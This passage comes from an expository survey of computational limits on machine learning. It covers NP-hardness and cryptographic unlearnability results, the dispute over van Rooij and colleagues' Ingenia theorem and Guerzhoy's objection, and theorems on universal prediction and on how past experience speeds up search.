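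The statistical-query bound is much weaker when the subset is small. Singhal and colleagues' task has about 17 trillion candidate subsets, so at the same margin the bound is only 17 million queries. A network with a million weights gets a million averages from each gradient, so it could make 17 million queries in 17 steps. The bound alone therefore can't explain why their network did little better than guessing.

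Noise defeats Gaussian elimination too. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability 10%. A few hundred examples still contain enough information to identify a subset of 100 positions, but one false equation spoils the solution. A learner could keep drawing new sets of 100 examples until it got one with no errors, which happens about once in 38,000 sets. That is feasible for 100 bits but hopeless for 1,000:

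| Method | Work for 100 bits | Work for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every subset | 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ subsets |
| Gaussian elimination, correct labels | about 10⁶ steps | about 10⁹ steps |
| Statistical queries, margin 0.001 | about 10²⁴ queries | about 10²⁹⁵ queries |
| Repeated elimination, 10% of labels wrong | about 38,000 runs | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ runs |

Cleverer methods for the noisy problem exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time. Most experts believe that none can, though nobody has proved it, and cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief.

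### Fitting a small neural network

Other hardness results use the theory of NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Many scheduling, routing and packing problems are NP-complete. Most experts believe no polynomial-time method exists for any of them, but this too is unproven.

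A threshold unit, the simplest artificial neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cutoff. Goldberg and colleagues describe how linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds weights that fit one unit to data in polynomial time whenever they exist. With three units, the problem becomes hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest's theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples correctly. A network may therefore be able to represent a rule even when there is no reliable way to find the weights.

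The theorem concerns the hardest sets of examples and requires the learner to output a three-unit network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as a proof that small networks are impossible to train in practice, since hardness of proper learning does not automatically carry over to improper learning.

Letting a learner write its rule in a different form can make an NP-hard search easy. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets every condition on one list or every condition on another, based on 100 yes-or-no features. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that finding two such lists that fit the data is NP-hard. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) places this among the main results on proper learning. But "A and B, or else C and D" is equivalent to four either-or conditions that must all hold: A or C, A or D, B or C, and B or D. There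 are only about 20,000 possible either-or conditions on 100 features, so a learner can start with all of them and delete each one that some approved applicant fails. The remaining conditions always fit the data. This makes the search trivial, but it raises the number of examples needed for 1% error, by the finite-class bound, from 22,000 to about 1.4 million.

Recent hardness results for neural networks are of the same kind as Blum and Rivest's. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich showed that training networks of ReLU units, a common type that outputs its total if positive and zero otherwise, is NP-hard even when the number of inputs is fixed. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest suitable network with two hidden layers is also NP-hard, and presents this as a justification for choosing network sizes by heuristics.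 The theorem does not rule out finding a somewhat larger network, which an engineer can usually accept.

### Finding a short program

A more general learner would accept any short program as its answer, as Solomonoff's theory recommends. In 1991 Ker-I Ko asked how hard it is to find a short, fast program that fits a set of labelled examples. He also showed that most of the usual proof techniques could not establish that the problem is NP-hard. Hirahara finally proved it three decades later. For a size limit of s bits and inputs of n bits, it is NP-hard to tell these two situations apart:

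- Some fast program of s bits labels every case correctly.
- Every program of up to s × n^ε bits, however slow, does barely better than guessing.

Here ε is not an error rate but an exponent that shrinks slowly as n grows. The gap between the two situations makes the result strong, because even a program moderately longer than the shortest is hard to find. (The proof uses a randomised translation from other NP problems, so a fast method for this one would give fast randomised methods for those.)

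In the first situation, the short program computes a hidden-subset rule, so Gaussian elimination can quickly find a subset that fits the data. Writing that subset down takes n bits, and it is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also fit. Hirahara's theorem is therefore more about compression than prediction. A learner that uses the n-bit rule can still predict with 1% error if it has about 69 more examples for each extra bit.

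Nobody has proved that improper PAC learning is NP-hard, and a proof would probably be difficult. Hirahara cites work by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showing that a common type of proof cannot succeed unless a widely held belief about complexity is false. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) lists the cases where NP-hardness has been proved. These cases restrict the form of the learner's answer, its length or the number of examples. The evidence that learning is hard without these restrictions comes from cryptography.

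### Functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to learn

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If one exists, cryptographers can use it to build a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a bit. Anyone with the key can compute the bit quickly, but without it, no efficient test can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips.

With 128-bit keys, the finite-class bound requires only about 9,200 examples for 1% error, but trying all the keys at 10¹⁸ a second would take 11 trillion years. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no fast learner can succeed. Suppose a fast learner could predict new outputs with 51% accuracy. An attacker could train it on the outputs of an unknown device and test it on 100,000 new inputs. If the device used the pseudorandom function, the learner would get about 51,000 right. If the device flipped a coin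 for each input, the learner would get about 50,000 right, give or take 160. The attacker could therefore tell the devices apart, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

This argument applies to improper learning, because it does not restrict the form of the learner's answer. It holds even if the learner can choose its own training inputs, and it also rules out learning that succeeds only on average over the keys. Valiant noted in 1984 that pseudorandom functions are unlearnable. Kearns and Valiant later showed that, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, the same is true of much simpler rules, including Boolean formulas and threshold networks with a fixed number of layers.

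Assuming that one-way functions exist is stronger than assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, because one-way functions must be hard to invert on average, not only in the worst case. But most everyday encryption is secure only if one-way functions exist, so anyone who expects a fast learner for all easily computed rules must also expect that encryption to fail.

### If one-way functions did not exist

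In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that the converse also holds, meaning that learning would be easy if one-way functions did not exist. They published few details, but Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) worked out the method and proved that it succeeds in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*.

Consider a function that takes t coin flips, runs them as a program on a universal computer for t steps and returns whatever the program prints. This function is easy to compute. If no one-way functions exist, it is also easy to reverse, and a learner can quickly draw a random program from among those whose output begins with the data so far. It then predicts the next part of that program's output. In effect, it samples from Solomonoff's prior with a time limit.

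For a source with s bits of hidden information, the learner needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations for its predicted probabilities to be within ε of the true ones, except with probability δ. With s = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.1, that is a million observations, up to a constant factor. Hirahara and Nanashima show that the absence of one-way functions is equivalent to average-case learnability in several forms, including predicting sequences, imitating a source of data and labelling new cases.

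The learner is fast only on average. It may be slow for some hidden information, although an efficient process rarely produces such information. The result also covers prediction but not action, and Hirahara and Nanashima point out that searching for the best plan in Hutter's AIXI might remain intractable.

Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. If a computer could quickly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit, a single polynomial-time learner could predict sequences from every efficient process. The paper also describes a predictor that, without any unproven assumption, predicts the next bit to any fixed accuracy whenever some efficient method can, but they concede that it may be too slow for practical use.

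*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) compares the cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist with the hardness of NP. Let ℓ be the number of bits of outside help that a sampling procedure needs to produce the labelled data. For random inputs with labels from an arbitrary rule, ℓ is 1, because one bit supplies the label. The learner must estimate the length of the shortest program that gets nearly all the labels right. One-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to estimate that length to within a factor of a certain constant times ℓ. Some problems in NP are hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ. Closing this small gap would prove that hard-on-average problems in NP always lead to unlearnable functions, but Hirahara and Nanashima caution that this will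 take new ideas.

### What the hard cases have in common

These computational results concern either worst cases or rules and data constructed to be hard. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to hide every pattern, and Hirahara's hard data sets encode other NP problems. The hidden-subset rule is simpler, but a learner can't make partial progress on it. If all 100 positions count, knowing 99 of the bits gives no information about the label.

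Changing the training data can make the same rule easy to learn. If each input contains a single 1, its label shows whether that position belongs to the subset. One hundred such examples are enough, statistical queries work well, and repeating each example a few dozen times overcomes the noise. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves more generally that, if one-way functions exist, an efficient learner can master some classes of rules for one source of inputs only by training on a different source.

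PAC learning also requires success on every source of inputs, including those that no efficient process could produce. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) show that learning can become much easier without this requirement.

Goldberg and colleagues see no conflict between the hardness proofs and the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that the methods in use can learn arbitrary circuits or break standard cryptography. Guerzhoy compares learning to satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general but easy when each condition involves only two values. A proof that a particular kind of data is intractable to learn from must show that this kind of data includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy argues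 that a published proof that achieving human-level AI through learning is intractable omits this step.

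## The dispute over a proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The proof that Guerzhoy criticises is the Ingenia theorem, from work by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Its name comes from Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation. They deny that anyone can recreate it from data in a reasonable time, whatever the method. Their argument runs as follows:

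1. Thought is computation, so some program produces human behaviour.
2. Building a human-like AI from data means solving a problem that they call AI-by-Learning.
3. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. By Hirahara's hardness theorem, Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised one.
5. Therefore AI-by-Learning has no fast method either, and nobody can build a human-like AI from data in a reasonable time.

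### The AI-by-Learning problem

The engineer can draw examples from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s, a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that people might show in situation s. Given a size limit K, the engineer must find a program A of at most K bits that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

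probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score from picking behaviours at random. Both δ(n) and ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

This requirement is very weak. If situations are 1,000 bits long and people might show 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours in each, choosing at random scores 1.56%. With δ and ε both set to 1/n, or 0.001, the program has to score only 1.66%, and the engineer's method is allowed to fail 999 times out of 1,000.

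Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, the engineer may use any present or future method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues consider the real problem at least as hard as this one.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver also gets a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

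- Some efficient program of at most k bits labels every input correctly.
- No program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin above one half is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The solver only has to decide whether the perfect program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concede that the problem is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection to human thought. They use it because Hirahara had already shown it to be hard.

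Suppose there is a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. The solver gives it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, with the inputs as situations, the labels as behaviours and K equal to k. The solver runs the learner many times, tests each resulting program on new examples and keeps the best. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program within the size limit could do so well. If it does not, then almost certainly no perfect program exists.

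Running the learner many times makes up for how little is required of it. Suppose that it succeeds only once in 100 runs, and that its successful programs are right 51% of the time. The chance that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. On 400,000 new examples, a successful program gets about 204,000 right, while random guessing gets about 200,000, give or take 320. A cutoff of 202,000 reliably separates the two.

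### What the size limit does

Hirahara and Nanashima, in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, describe deriving the hardness of learning from the hardness of NP as a decades-old challenge. Van Rooij and colleagues can derive one from the other because the AI-by-Learning problem limits the length of the program, which puts it in a setting that Hirahara describes as between proper and improper learning.

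On Hirahara's hard examples, Gaussian elimination quickly finds an accurate rule of about n bits, which fits in a kilobyte if a situation takes 8,000 bits. The engineer fails only when the limit K is too small to hold that rule. Van Rooij and colleagues let the engineer raise K by adding memory, but on these examples one more kilobyte would remove the difficulty.

Without the size limit, the hardness of NP may not be enough to prove the theorem. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) study a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and find that learning distributions would be feasible there. The theorem holds without the limit under the stronger assumption that one-way functions exist, because pseudorandom functions are then unlearnable.

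### Current systems as "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that existing AI systems cannot approximate human behaviour. Their reasoning is that engineers built these systems in a limited time, so either the method was fast or somebody stopped it early, and the theorem rules out success in both cases. They call such systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

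Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly model separate abilities and quickly join the models, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. This argument alone doesn't show that the pieces are hard to build, since the difficulty could lie only in joining them. The researchers answer that abilities such as language and reasoning are already open-ended, so the theorem applies to each of them too.

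Even if the theorem applies to human behaviour, it is weak evidence about existing systems, because intractability implies no particular error rate for a particular system on situations of a given length. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing systems fail to meet the theorem's standard. This conclusion is even stranger given how low that standard is. Almost all random strings of letters are gibberish, so a chatbot that gives a sensible reply one time in a hundred is already far above chance.

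Van Rooij and Guest restated the thesis in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in a psychology journal in June 2026. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning. They softened their claim about existing systems between the preprint and the printed version. In the preprint, they held that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human thought and behaviour in any reliable way, though they allowed in a footnote that systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". In the printed version, they changed the wording to "cannot realistically" and limited the claim to doing so across all domains.

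### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy argues that D has two meanings in the proof. D is the source of human behaviour in the main text, but in the appendix the learner has to succeed "regardless of the distribution D", which can be any source that a computer can sample from efficiently. The reduction works only with the second meaning. A learner that imitates people well might fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance examples, and no contradiction would follow.

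If D can be any efficient source, the theorem is sound, but AI-by-Learning is a misleading name for the problem. The problem is then to learn any efficiently computable function from examples, which computer scientists have known to be infeasible since Valiant's 1984 paper.

Guerzhoy shows the effect by replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would make ImageNet unlearnable, yet neural networks have been learning it since 2012. Guerzhoy also adds a plainly easy task, telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, because a defender might reply that ImageNet is intractable and that engineers somehow succeeded anyway.

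The average brightness of a 10,000-pixel image has about 2.55 million possible values. A learner that considers only cutoffs on this average needs fewer than 1,800 examples for 1% error with 95% confidence, by the finite-class bound. The task stays easy for images of any size, so the growth of the problem does not explain the difference.

In Guerzhoy's comparison with satisfiability, the easy cases are easy because of their structure. When every condition has the form "A or B", ruling out A forces B. A program can follow these chains of consequences and check whether any value and its opposite each force the other. If this never happens, a solution exists. For 1,000 true-or-false values, this replaces a search through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations with a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of conditions. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, chess moves follow the rules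 of chess, and the photographs that people respond to have regularities at every scale. Nobody has shown that this structure makes human behaviour easy to learn, but the proof does not account for it.

The engineer's advantages also do not make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the imaginary task easier than the real one, but having to handle every efficient source makes it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues do not show that the advantages outweigh this added difficulty.

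Inductive bias is a further difficulty for any proof of this kind. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists. If it does, a method that ignores its data and prints that program solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost at once. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists mathematically, so no proof can rule out a fast method for human behaviour alone. A useful hardness result would have to cover a class of data sources and a learner that does not know which of them it faces. The class of all efficient sources is too broad for a result about it to apply to people, while a class containing only human behaviour makes the problem trivial.

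### Possible repairs

One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is varied enough to count as almost arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has implied on social media that the proof's restriction to sources a computer can sample efficiently matters. This restriction excludes very little, since even a source in which people usually answer in ungrammatical nonsense satisfies it. Going further would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and none exists.

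Another repair to the proof relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention that a person with pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything computable. Some human behaviour might therefore be the output of unlearnable functions, such as messages encrypted by hand.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but the data might then include their intermediate steps, which could make the rule much easier to learn. It might also include computer code for the algorithm. If the experimenter removes the intermediate steps and keeps the key secret, prediction can become impossible merely because information is missing. For instance, a one-time pad hides each bit of a message with a random bit that is never used again, and nobody can predict the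 result without the pad, however much computing power they have.

The repair also conflicts with the theorem's low standard for success. Suppose that 1% of situations involve encryption by hand, and that a program does no better than chance on them. If chance is 50% and the program scores 60% on everything else, its overall score is 59.9%, which easily meets that standard. The unlearnable cases would have to make up almost all of human behaviour to rule out even slight success. A defender could instead require success on every kind of situation, but failing to break codes would hardly show that a system is unlike a person.

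*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest still cite the theorem as settled in their 2026 article, and their preprint does not cite Guerzhoy.

### The assumption about NP

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also questions whether sceptics are entitled to assume that NP problems have no fast methods. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If the sceptics' assumption makes producing such creatures intractable, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the assumption.

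This is a fair challenge to the broad claim in the abstract of van Rooij and colleagues' paper that creating human-level cognition is intractable. It is a weaker challenge to the theorem, which concerns copying behaviour from examples. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to copy and did not have to produce humans in particular, so it could have succeeded quickly even if AI-by-Learning is hard.

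### What the two sides have proved

Van Rooij and colleagues proved that, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms, no fast learner can find a better-than-chance program within the size limit for every efficient source that has a perfect one. The proof does not show that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn.

Guerzhoy has not proved that learning human-level AI from data is one of the easy cases, and he does not claim to. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. They are right that guaranteeing success would require a method that provably works in realistic time. But engineers often succeed without such a guarantee, and its absence does not make success unlikely.

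Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether current systems are decoys. Van Rooij and Guest have a separate argument against treating such systems as theories of the mind, which would hold even if a system imitated people perfectly. Accurate predictions don't necessarily explain what they predict. Tide tables, for example, were accurate long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes the tides.

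## Theory of how structure and past experience make general learning faster

The hardness proofs apply to learners that must succeed on every efficient source of data, including sources built to hide their pattern. Other theorems require less of the learner, or assume it has more to work with, such as a simulator of the world or experience of earlier tasks. Under these conditions a single general method can be fast, but each theorem assumes something a real learner may lack.

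### Learning from any efficient process

The finite-class bound assumes that cases arrive independently, which they seldom do. Tomorrow's weather, for example, depends on today's. Voitovych and colleagues drop this assumption. In their setting, the learner sees T cases in turn, predicts each one's label and then finds out the right label. An unknown process produces the cases, and each case may depend on all the earlier ones. They require only that some program can simulate this process in polynomial time, which many scientists believe is true of natural processes in general.

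The result applies to classes of rules with a small Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label every number above some cutoff "yes" and all others "no" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". The inspection rules with 20 ranges have a VC dimension of 40, and the hidden-subset rules on 100 bits have one of 100. When cases are independent, a learner can learn a class from a limited number of examples if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension.

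If cases are not drawn independently, even a cutoff can be impossible to learn. Suppose that the cutoff is a random number between 0 and 1, and that each new case lies midway between the largest number labelled "no" so far and the smallest labelled "yes". Given the earlier labels, each new label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", so the learner gets about half of them wrong however long it continues. But a process can generate such cases only if it has information about the cutoff, and 1,000 cases require about 1,000 of its binary digits. Almost no cutoff has a program much shorter than its digits, so a process with a short program can almost never continue generating such cases.

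Let d be the VC dimension of the class and K the length in bits of the shortest fast program for the process. Voitovych and colleagues give one algorithm whose expected number of mistakes is at most on the order of

d log T + d × 2^(K + 2 log K)

The second term does not depend on T, so the share of mistakes falls towards zero over a long enough run. The algorithm needs a limit on the process's running time but no other information about it. It starts by running random programs to generate imaginary cases. A K-bit program comes up about once in 2^K runs, so the true process contributes a small but fixed share of these cases. The algorithm then lists every way the class can label a sample of them and fits a rule to each labelling. On the real cases, it follows one rule at a time, picked at random with heavier rules more likely, and cuts the weight of every rule that makes a mistake.

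The list of labellings makes the running time exponential in the VC dimension, d. A class of dimension 1 can label 1,000 cases in at most 1,001 ways, and a class of dimension 2 in at most about 500,000. For dimension 40, the limit is about 6 × 10⁷¹. The inspection rules have dimension 40, although they are easy to learn from independent cases. Voitovych and colleagues prove that any algorithm that relies on the same kind of simulator and fitting procedure takes exponential time for at least one class.

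The algorithm also needs a procedure that quickly finds a rule in the class that fits any given labelled cases, whenever such a rule exists. Gaussian elimination does this for hidden subsets, but the task is NP-hard for Blum and Rivest's three-unit network. The true labelling rule must also belong to the class and stay fixed. If it can lie outside the class, the guarantee fails even for cutoffs with a perfect simulator, because the learner may keep making many more mistakes than the best cutoff would.

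The bound on mistakes is also weak. For a 20-bit process, its second term is about 400 million times d. An exponential-time version of the algorithm reduces that term to about 20 times d, so the fast version saves time by allowing far more mistakes.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the learner has a stronger simulator, one that takes everything seen so far and returns a plausible continuation. A learner can then run in time polynomial in both T and d, even if the true rule is outside the class, though the fitting procedure must be able to find the best rule when none fits perfectly. Such simulators exist for some physical systems, including those whose state changes by a fixed linear rule plus noise. In these systems, the learner can predict well even when it has too little data to identify the rule. But if one-way functions exist, no fast simulator can continue a given history for every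 efficient process, so this approach requires some knowledge of what kind of process produces the data.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to do the heavy computation once, in advance. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, trained neural networks to predict the output of random computer programs. They aimed to build Solomonoff's predictor into a network's weights.

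The code is generated at random, so the outputs follow a version of the universal prior. Among the outputs that begin with 010101, the fraction that continue with 0 is the probability that the prior assigns to 0 as the next bit. A network with the lowest possible prediction loss must reproduce all such fractions, so it would make the same predictions as the prior without running any programs.

The programs used a language with seven instructions. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output, which makes this version of the prior computable. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory implies.

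In a separate experiment, the training sequences came from random prediction suffix trees, the models inside MC-AIXI-CTW. Context tree weighting computes the best possible predictions for these sequences exactly. The largest transformer matched those predictions on sequences of 256 symbols, the length it was trained on, but failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, did much better at the longer length.

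Training transformers on random programs only slightly improved their accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that random programs rarely resemble the tasks people care about, whereas people write the text that language models learn from. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the prior remains universal even if the programs are not sampled with fair coin flips. One alternative way of sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Changing the sampling in this way amounts to choosing a different universal computer.

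The theory behind the method assumes that the network can represent the target predictor and that training finds it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. If one-way functions exist, at least one of the assumptions must fail as the limits on the programs loosen, because the programs will then include pseudorandom functions. The ideal predictor can learn these functions from a modest amount of data, but no fast network can.

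Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim that ordinary language-model training already approximates the universal prior. They treat a model plus a compressed text as a program that prints the original text. The better the model predicts the text, the shorter this program is. But any compression method yields such programs, and Wan and Mei do not bound how much longer theirs are than the shortest ones. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression does not show that a model weights all programs by length. The objection is sound, but it does not settle how closely a model's predictions match those of the universal prior on a given task.

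### What an imperfect copy costs

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small training error can worsen predictions. They call each source of sequences an environment, and its weight w is the share of training sequences that come from it. The ideal predictor is the weighted average of all the environments. Suppose a trained predictor's total log loss, which penalizes giving low probabilities to what actually happens, exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most η bits per sequence on average. Then its extra squared error, averaged over environments by weight, is at most η ln 2. In a single environment of weight w, the extra error can be on the order of η/w.

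If η = 0.01, the average extra error over a whole sequence is below 0.007, which is too small to notice. But in an environment with weight w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, η/w is over 10,000, while the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14.

Li and Teng prove that the large error is possible by building a predictor that has it. They choose an environment that always produces the same sequence z, and an opening stretch y of z that has a low probability q in the training mix. The flawed predictor matches the ideal one except when the sequence begins with y and continues along z, where it gives 0 and 1 equal chances for the next N symbols.

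Each of these coin-flip predictions adds at most one bit of loss, but only in the fraction q of sequences that begin with y, so the average added loss is at most qN bits. The predictor can therefore make N = η/q of them and stay within its limit of η bits. In the environment that produces z, the opening y always occurs, and each coin-flip prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error. With η = 0.01 and q = 2⁻²⁰, the predictor makes more than 10,000 coin-flip predictions in a row, yet any test that averages over the training mix would show at most a tiny loss.

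The construction explains how a model can score well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly on a rare kind of task. It shows that a low average loss allows such failures, but not that training usually produces them. Real networks may have more evenly spread errors.

Another theorem covers the cases in between, where the test mix gives no environment more than C times its training weight. The extra error is then on the order of log C + Cη. If trainers devote 1% of the data to the one-in-a-million environment, C is at most 100, and the total error there is below 9 if training reaches the same η as before. This supports the common practice of adding targeted or artificial data for important but rare tasks. Mixing old data into later training protects earlier skills for the same reason.

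The theorem also quantifies Sterkenburg's objection about the choice of universal computer. If a predictor trains with the prior of one computer and faces tasks weighted by the prior of another, C can be as large as 4^c, where c is the greatest difference in program length between the two. For c = 300, this is about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, so even a tiny training error could make the guarantee useless. Li and Teng's results for predictors trained on finite data cover only test sequences as long as the training sequences. They leave open the problem of longer test sequences, on which the transformers of Grau-Moya and colleagues failed.

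### Experience as a saving in search time

Given a verifier, Levin search will eventually find the right answer without any past experience. Achille and Soatto argue that experience then helps only by making the search faster. If a solution takes T steps to produce and the searcher gives it probability p, finding it takes about T/p steps. Raising p by a factor of 2¹⁰ makes the search about a thousand times faster.

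Achille and Soatto express this as an equation:

log₂(greatest speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, or the working that leads to it, and D is the training data. I(h : D) is their algorithmic mutual information, the number of bits by which D shortens the shortest description of h. In the earlier example, the best solver was 100 bits long and took one millisecond. Training data that share 90 bits with it leave only 10 bits to search for:

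| Bits shared with the training data | Bits left to search for | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 50 | 50 | 36,000 years |
| 70 | 30 | 12 days |
| 80 | 20 | 17 minutes |
| 90 | 10 | 1 second |

Data can share information with a new solution when the same parts appear in both. Programmers give a short name to a routine they use often, and mathematicians name a theorem instead of proving it again. Any later solution that uses the routine or theorem then has a shorter description. A hint in a prompt also shortens the description, and ten relevant bits can make the search 1,024 times faster.

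If an unchanging source of tasks has a shortest program of K bits, the logarithm of the speed-up from experience cannot exceed K, however many examples the learner sees. The universal prior has a very short program, so if tasks came from it, past solutions would share almost nothing with new ones and experience would barely help. This is surprising because learning theory usually treats simplicity as a help. Experience helps most in a world with an endless stock of facts and methods that recur from task to task.

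Human writing seems to come from such a world. According to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that a text of n tokens shares with its next n tokens keeps growing as n^β, with β about 0.8. Achille and Soatto extend the law to stretches of unequal length. After training on n tokens, the speed-up for a solution T tokens long is then

log₂(speed-up) = T^β − βT / n^(1−β)

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, training can save at most about 1,585 bits. A billion training tokens save 1,458 bits and a trillion save 1,553. Only the trend is meaningful, because Hilberg's law gives a rate of growth, not exact amounts. Each missing bit doubles the search time, so the 32 bits still missing after a trillion tokens would make the search about four billion times slower. Coming within one bit of the maximum would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Achille and Soatto suggest that about 100,000 tokens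 are enough for solutions of this length, but they raise the length to the power 1.25, while their own formula gives a power of 5.

The speed-up equation also assumes that the learner can extract all the information in the data. If D is the product of two large prime numbers, it fully determines those primes, so the shared information is as large as it can be. Yet no known method lets an ordinary computer find them quickly. I(h : D) is therefore an upper limit on the benefit of experience, and a learner with limited time may gain far less.

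### Savants

A solver with a verifier and no penalty for time can get a perfect score by trying every possible solution. Achille and Soatto call such systems savants and warn that scaling up could produce them. A small model has to learn from its training data to finish within its time limit. As its available computation grows, it can replace more of that learning with brute force and still score perfectly. Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of computation and penalising long searches during training.

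According to the speed-up equation, each doubling of a solver's time budget replaces only one bit of learning from experience. In the 100-bit example, a solver with one second needs 90 bits from experience, and a solver with 12 days, about a million times as long, still needs 70. Brute force can make up for a moderate lack of insight, but on problems this hard it cannot replace most of what a solver has to know.

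Achille and Soatto add that time pressure can favour heuristics over correct rules. An animal might use the laws of physics to work out how a feather falls, but the calculation could take too long to be useful. It does better to remember that feathers fall slowly, even though this is false in a vacuum. If similar situations keep coming up, relying on a collection of such rules may be the best use of limited time. When conditions change, the animal has to be able to reason afresh.

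### The structure that a limited learner can extract

Kolmogorov complexity does not account for running time, so it is a poor measure of what a real learner gains from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero as an example. This DeepMind program reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the training method fit in a short program, so by the standard measures the trained network contains almost no information, even though knowing the rules is not enough to make anyone a strong player.

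Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", as a measure of the structure that a learner with a given time limit can extract from data. Among the programs that can predict the data within that limit, they choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The program's length is the epiplexity. The number of bits needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the information that looks random to such a learner.

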